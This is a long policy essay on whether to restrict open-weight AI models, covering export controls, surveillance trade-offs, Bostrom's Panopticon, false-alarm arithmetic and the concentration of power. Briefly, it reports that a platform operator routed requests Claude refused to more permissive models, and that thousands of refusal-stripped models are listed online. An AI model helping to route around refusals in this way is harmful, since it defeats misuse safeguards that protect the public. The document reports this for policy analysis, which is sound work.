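According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Chinese laboratories supply nearly all up-to-date open language models. If the United States banned open releases by its own companies, a malicious person could still download a Chinese model, so the ban would do little to reduce the danger. It would also deprive American researchers of domestic open models.

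The US government has so far avoided such a ban. After Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials in Washington discussed limiting powerful open models made in the United States, and the signatories of the letter objected. Kommersant reports that on 4 August the government settled on new rules for reviewing frontier models, which exempt open models, including foreign ones. Hess (2026) adds in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review is supposed to be voluntary and that the White House has no current plans to publish its framework. The exemption is odd because a company can withdraw a closed model after release but nobody can withdraw an open one.

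Officials have considered narrower measures against Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models. According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. By November, officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might embarrass a company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but it would not affect a malicious person running a model in private.

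Restricting the computing used for training may be more effective. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. According to *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times), the Commerce Department in November restricted American exports to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. This could slow the training of future Chinese models, and it doesn't require China's consent. It cannot affect models that people have already downloaded, and it may make cooperation harder, since American officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

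China may also restrict open models for its own reasons. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor quoted in Dawn, predicted that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. But Transpacifica notes that Alibaba had already kept an earlier top model closed, apparently for business reasons, so the latest decision may not be a response to government pressure.

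The October proposals would not necessarily stop open releases. According to Akin, they would exempt technology already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release. Read literally, the rules could prevent a company from licensing its weights to one foreign customer while allowing it to give them to everyone. The proposals also mention automatic authorization for open-source technology, which suggests that a developer might have to apply before publishing. The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

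One part, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide from the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, this includes licensing model weights for use abroad, and companies should not rely on the open-source concessions until the final rules take effect. For now, developers abroad face uncertainty. Indian businesses building on DeepSeek and Qwen, for example, cannot be sure of future releases, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

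The purpose of export controls also affects how much they would reduce catastrophic risk. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) justify China's controls as a way to protect national security and keep core technology in the country. Controls with that aim will mostly restrict the best models, which are not always the most dangerous.

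A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 helps developers comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it advises developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because open models are hard to monitor after release, it encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards applied beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to later users. The French company Mistral reportedly committed to the code, but when Özcan and colleagues wrote, it was unclear how many open-weight developers elsewhere would follow.

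An agreement covering both American and Chinese developers would deal with the holdout problem directly. Bengio and colleagues call the misuse of open models a shared international concern, and contributors to the Singapore Consensus include staff from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. But the Consensus is a research agenda and commits no one to withholding a model. Governments could agree on how to test retrained models more easily than on a ban, because each could still decide what to do with the results. Until there is an agreement, a country acting alone will probably gain more from screening DNA orders and repairing software than from restricting its own developers.

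## Comparing the surveillance that each choice requires

Whichever release rule a government chooses, it requires surveillance. If anyone may download a model with a dangerous research ability, safety depends on noticing the few who misuse it, which means watching people, the materials they buy and the computers they use. If developers withhold that ability, governments have to watch the organizations that train, store and publish models.

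A government that restricts publication has far fewer parties to watch than one that allows it. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, so perhaps a few dozen organizations can do it, whereas eight billion people might misuse a published model. But that number of organizations grows as training gets cheaper, and a government that wanted to keep a given model scarce would eventually have to watch universities and medium-sized companies too. Copies already in circulation are even harder to control. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for models that have had their refusals removed. Finding such copies would mean searching private machines, so a rule against publication can realistically cover only future models.

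The two choices also don't differ sharply in the surveillance they require. People would still need watching if models stayed closed, because a well-meaning researcher may publish a dangerous discovery made with one. If models are released, it may be enough to watch suppliers rather than everyone when a weapon needs a rare ingredient. Vetted downloads, which Özcan and colleagues suggest for some models, combine a little of both approaches. The table compares four kinds of surveillance, with rough guesses about their scale.

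| Whom somebody watches | How many | What the watchers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all the time | 8 billion people | Very little, if the system worked |
| Buyers of hazardous materials | Many thousands of laboratories and companies | Software, and weapons made from common things |
| Users of closed models | Hundreds of millions of people | Private copies of open models |
| Developers of leading models | Dozens of organizations | Models already published, and discoveries made with permitted ones |

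### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his example of the first kind the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone.

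People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use such a system.

When a person runs an open model on their own machine, nobody else sees their requests. Bostrom notes that the authorities in his Panopticon would not need to break encryption, because the tags would show them everything people type and everything on their screens. A government would need something with a similar reach to watch private use of an open model as closely as a company can watch its own customers. Much less surveillance would be enough only against weapons that need scarce materials.

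Bostrom calculates that a system costing about $140 a person each year could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. His claim was therefore correct only by the second measure. By 2025, growth had reduced the share of GDP needed to spend the same $140 a person to just under 1 per cent at market rates and about 0.6 per cent at purchasing power parity. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and computing, which sell for similar prices everywhere, while purchasing power parity is better for estimating the cost of officers' wages.

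Bostrom uses the $140 figure to illustrate how far the price might fall, and doesn't claim that anyone could build the system for that today. The price would also be a larger share of output in poor countries than the world average. In a country with an output of $700 a person, it would be a fifth. If one attacker anywhere could kill billions, richer countries would have to pay for surveillance in the poorest ones, and would presumably want some control over it.

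Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. That may be true, but the savings would depend on governments using the system against crimes like theft, not only against mass murder.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose the system watches eight billion people, of whom one in a million is dangerous. If it detects every dangerous person and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags 8,000 dangerous people and about 8 million innocent ones. Because dangerous people are so rare, only about one in a thousand of those flagged is dangerous, even though the system classifies 99.9 per cent of people correctly.

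Bostrom supposes that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He offers this as a prediction and doesn't recommend the policy. Jailing everyone flagged in the example would mean a thousand innocent people for every plotter, ten times the ratio he imagines the public accepting. Matching his ratio would require cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, and 800,000 innocent people would still be in prison.

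A thousand false alarms for every real one could be acceptable if a flag led only to a second look. An officer who spent ten minutes on each of 8 million recordings would need about 1.3 million hours, or a year's work for about 740 people. If this second check cleared 99 per cent of the innocent, 80,000 innocent people would remain, ten for each plotter. However, the second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. An amateur chemist who looks suspicious to the software may look just as suspicious to the officer. The workload also depends on how often the software reassesses each person. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, reviewing the recordings would take about 167,000 officers working eight hours a day.

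Bostrom mentions two milder policies in his endnotes. A state could bar weak suspects from the equipment and materials they would need, or require the tag only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern." Barring 8 million people from buying certain laboratory equipment would be unfair to almost all of them, but far less harmful than jailing them.

Watching a more dangerous group also helps. If one in 10,000 buyers of some hazardous material were dangerous, instead of one in a million, the same software would produce ten false alarms for each real one. Watching 100,000 people who can run a large open model would produce only about 100 false alarms in total. But if those people were no more dangerous than average, the expected number of real threats among them would be only 0.1, so there would still be a thousand false alarms for each real one.

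All of this assumes perfect detection. If the system missed 1 per cent of the 8,000 dangerous people, 80 would remain free. Civilization might survive 80 attacks that each destroyed a city, but if a single attack could kill billions, stopping 99 per cent of the attackers would accomplish almost nothing. Universal surveillance would therefore have to be almost perfect to protect against the black balls that best justify it, and making the software more sensitive would usually produce more false alarms.

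### Monitoring by companies and police

AI companies already monitor their customers on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, which is about 3 per cent of the appeals and 0.1 per cent of the bans. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because most banned users didn't appeal and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. The bans also cover breaches of its commercial terms and its rules about supported countries, so most may be unrelated to dangerous research. Losing an account does much less harm than going to prison, so a company can accept more mistakes than a court could.

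Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. In one, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. In May 2026 the company banned the accounts and told government authorities and other AI companies what it had found. The platform's operator was back within days, and he later changed it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

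This is good evidence both that a provider can notice suspicious work and that a ban may only delay a determined organization. The platform also shows that strict monitoring of one model achieves less when a user can send a refused request to another model. A private copy of an open model would be the hardest alternative to monitor.

Recognizing harmful intent was harder than finding the accounts. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries to protect them, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In two of the five cases, both involving toxins, the work went ahead largely unimpeded because the filters mainly exist to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic said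 it banned those accounts because the users were in unsupported countries. So the monitoring partly enforces a company's rules about who may be a customer, as well as preventing dangerous research.

Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If they had used an AI model, someone reading their requests would have found no malicious intent, because they had none.

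The company concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Scientists would have to reveal who they are and what they are working on, but they would know about the monitoring and could decide whether using the model was worth the loss of privacy. This intrudes much less than secretly watching the public, though scientists with no alternative may feel they have little choice.

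Policing is harder when the model is open. In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, George Balston urges the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to such models before serious criminals use them routinely.

When a hosting company runs the model, investigators at least have someone to approach, but the company may not have looked for misuse. A review of the public documentation of five prominent hosts found no mention of a compulsory safety filter on every request and answer. Customers could often choose whether to use a filter, so someone with bad intentions can look for a host or setting without one.

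People who run a model themselves need to deal with few others. Balston estimates that the equipment for a leading open model released in July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. Renting is therefore cheaper for anyone who needs the model for less than about seven months. Renting also leaves a record with the owner of the chips, so a government could require the owners of large clusters to check their customers' identities without monitoring what those customers do. The rule would miss anyone who bought the equipment or used a model small enough to run on a home computer.

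Wider powers would also go to agencies that the public can hardly monitor. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a report by the campaign group Privacy International, says that intelligence agencies carry out advanced AI processing almost entirely in secret. A companion report concludes that Britain's Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps in the rules on how the agencies use AI. If that is right, applying the same powers to open models would extend those powers before anyone had made them safe.

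### Objections to surveillance and global governance

Bostrom raises several of the main objections, including one about what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, so a government could build the surveillance system early and keep most of it switched off. A later government would then only have to switch it on. He quotes a 2013 warning about cameras in homes that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and would give too much power to anyone who later used it in panic or malice. Even without a tyrant, people might stop saying anything unpopular if they knew that everything they said was on record.

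Global governance carries a similar danger. Bostrom says that if one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, no state could be allowed to leave that risk uncontrolled, not even a well-run state whose constitution protects privacy. Somebody would need the power to overrule such a state. If a harmful ideology or interest group then captured the world authority that held this power, no rival country would be left to show a better way. He adds that the authority could prevent devastation without being legitimate, since one dominant superpower could impose the same measures on everyone else.

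A rough calculation shows when such a system might be worth its danger. With 100,000 holders and the earlier assumptions, the ten-year risk of devastation was about 1 per cent. A system that stopped 90 per cent of attacks would lower it to 0.1 per cent. If the system had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of turning into a tyranny, the chance over ten years would be about 4.9 per cent. The system would then be worth having only if tyranny were less than about a fifth as bad as devastation. With the table's much higher risk of 63 per cent, the same system would lower the risk to 9.5 per cent, and the case for it would be very strong. Nobody knows which risk is closer to the truth. The calculation also leaves out how long a tyranny would last, and one that could detect every plot against it might last very long.

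It also assumes that the state would use its power to prevent the catastrophe. Even someone who cared only about preventing catastrophes could doubt this. Economists have long criticized farm subsidies as wasteful, but most countries keep them because they benefit a small, well-organized group. A state that could see everything might likewise protect itself and its supporters first. The Soviet Union's close surveillance of its citizens would have stopped a private group from making biological weapons, but the state was making them itself through its Biopreparat program.

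This objection counts heavily against a permanent, general system. It is weaker against a temporary system with one narrow purpose, if people could be sure that the system would stay that way. People who raise the objection also can't assume that vaccines or protective equipment would make surveillance unnecessary, since a technology that ordinary defences can handle isn't a black ball.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson accepts Bostrom's search for unnoticed advantages of stronger governance, but wants an equally serious search for unnoticed disadvantages. He also worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and mentions the policy world's poor response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. He gives no details of that episode, so it is more a reason for caution than proof of a general rule. He thinks the best lesson may be to improve governance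 first, so that it brings more benefits and fewer drawbacks.

Ćirković argues that repression could create more of the people whom surveillance is supposed to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilization to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so stronger surveillance could lead to a vicious circle in which more repression produces more enemies of civilization.

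Ćirković supports this with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarian regimes, but he has no measurements of how many people repression has radicalized. Even in the novel, the heroine's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of his ecological beliefs rather than repression. But the effect doesn't have to be large to defeat a weak system. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be attackers and stopped 40 per cent of them, attacks would rise by 20 per cent, whereas stopping 90 per cent would reduce attacks by 80 per cent. So the vicious circle is a stronger argument against clumsy repression than against very effective policing. Ćirković recommends deradicalization programmes as well as limits on totalitarian movements. He also defends Bostrom against some critics, and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be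 necessary.

Bostrom responds to the danger of abuse by arguing that the hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone strongly opposes, so it gives no reason to police opinions or minor crimes. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if it kept a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis. He does not say whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh their harms.

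Bostrom's most practical suggestion is "structured transparency". The system would work only if several independent bodies agreed, and each official would see only the information they needed, with names and other details removed where possible. Suppose five bodies must all approve a search, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that all five are corrupt is 1 in 100,000. But if each also had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, at least one would block a justified search 41 per cent of the time. Requiring any three of the five to approve would cut the chance of blocking a justified search to about 0.9 per cent, but raise the chance that corrupt bodies could approve a search on their own to the same level. The risk of corruption would be much higher if one government appointed all five bodies, because it could corrupt them together. Bostrom thinks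 there may be no fundamental technical barrier to a system that is effective and fairly resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

### Dependence on those who hold the strongest models

Keeping the strongest models closed reduces the need to watch everyone else, but it leaves a few companies and governments with abilities that others lack. Suppose ten developers each give 500 employees unrestricted access. If one person in a million wants to destroy civilization, the chance that any of these 5,000 people does is about 0.5 per cent. But many of them, or their employers, will want money, influence or an advantage for their country. Restriction therefore replaces a danger from a very rare motive with one from common motives.

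Bostrom writes in an endnote that a ruler today who killed much of the population would usually cause a revolt and ruin the economy. An AI police force that could suppress any resistance and robots that could replace workers might remove both restraints. He thinks the same technologies would often give a ruler less reason to kill, since the regime would already be secure and very rich. But a ruler who doesn't need the population's work or consent also has little reason to give people political rights.

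Less dramatic forms of dependence already exist. In June 2026, a US order cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5, and they had no say in it. Nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from them. An open release is dangerous because it is permanent, but that permanence also protects honest users from companies and governments that change their minds.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that advanced models deserve some attention from security officials. But it warns that "a narrow few" increasingly decide who may use them, as a matter of national security and on terms others cannot see. It lists fragmentation, exclusion and capture as the consequences. Exclusion would affect much of the world even if the officials acted in good faith, because scientists in a country without a leading developer would need foreign permission to do the best research, including research on vaccines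 and other defences.

Companies could also gain from restrictions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but warns in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that limiting access may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. If both points are correct, a restriction could increase the power of a few firms while stopping mainly amateurs. That might still be worthwhile against a weapon that amateurs could use, but not against one that only a skilled group could make.

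According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, open models reduce market concentration. But they spread power less evenly than the word "open" suggests. Most people need a hosting company to run a leading model, and everyone depends on the few developers who can afford to train the next one, and those developers may stop releasing their models. A university that downloads a model keeps it permanently, but the model will fall further behind each year if nobody releases a better one.

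Governments could limit the power of closed developers by requiring published rules for access, independent appeals against bans and equal treatment of foreign scientists. Inspecting a few dozen companies is far easier than watching eight billion people. But an independent inspector would be hard to find, because the governments best placed to inspect the companies also want the strongest models for themselves, and at least one has already decided which foreigners may use those models.
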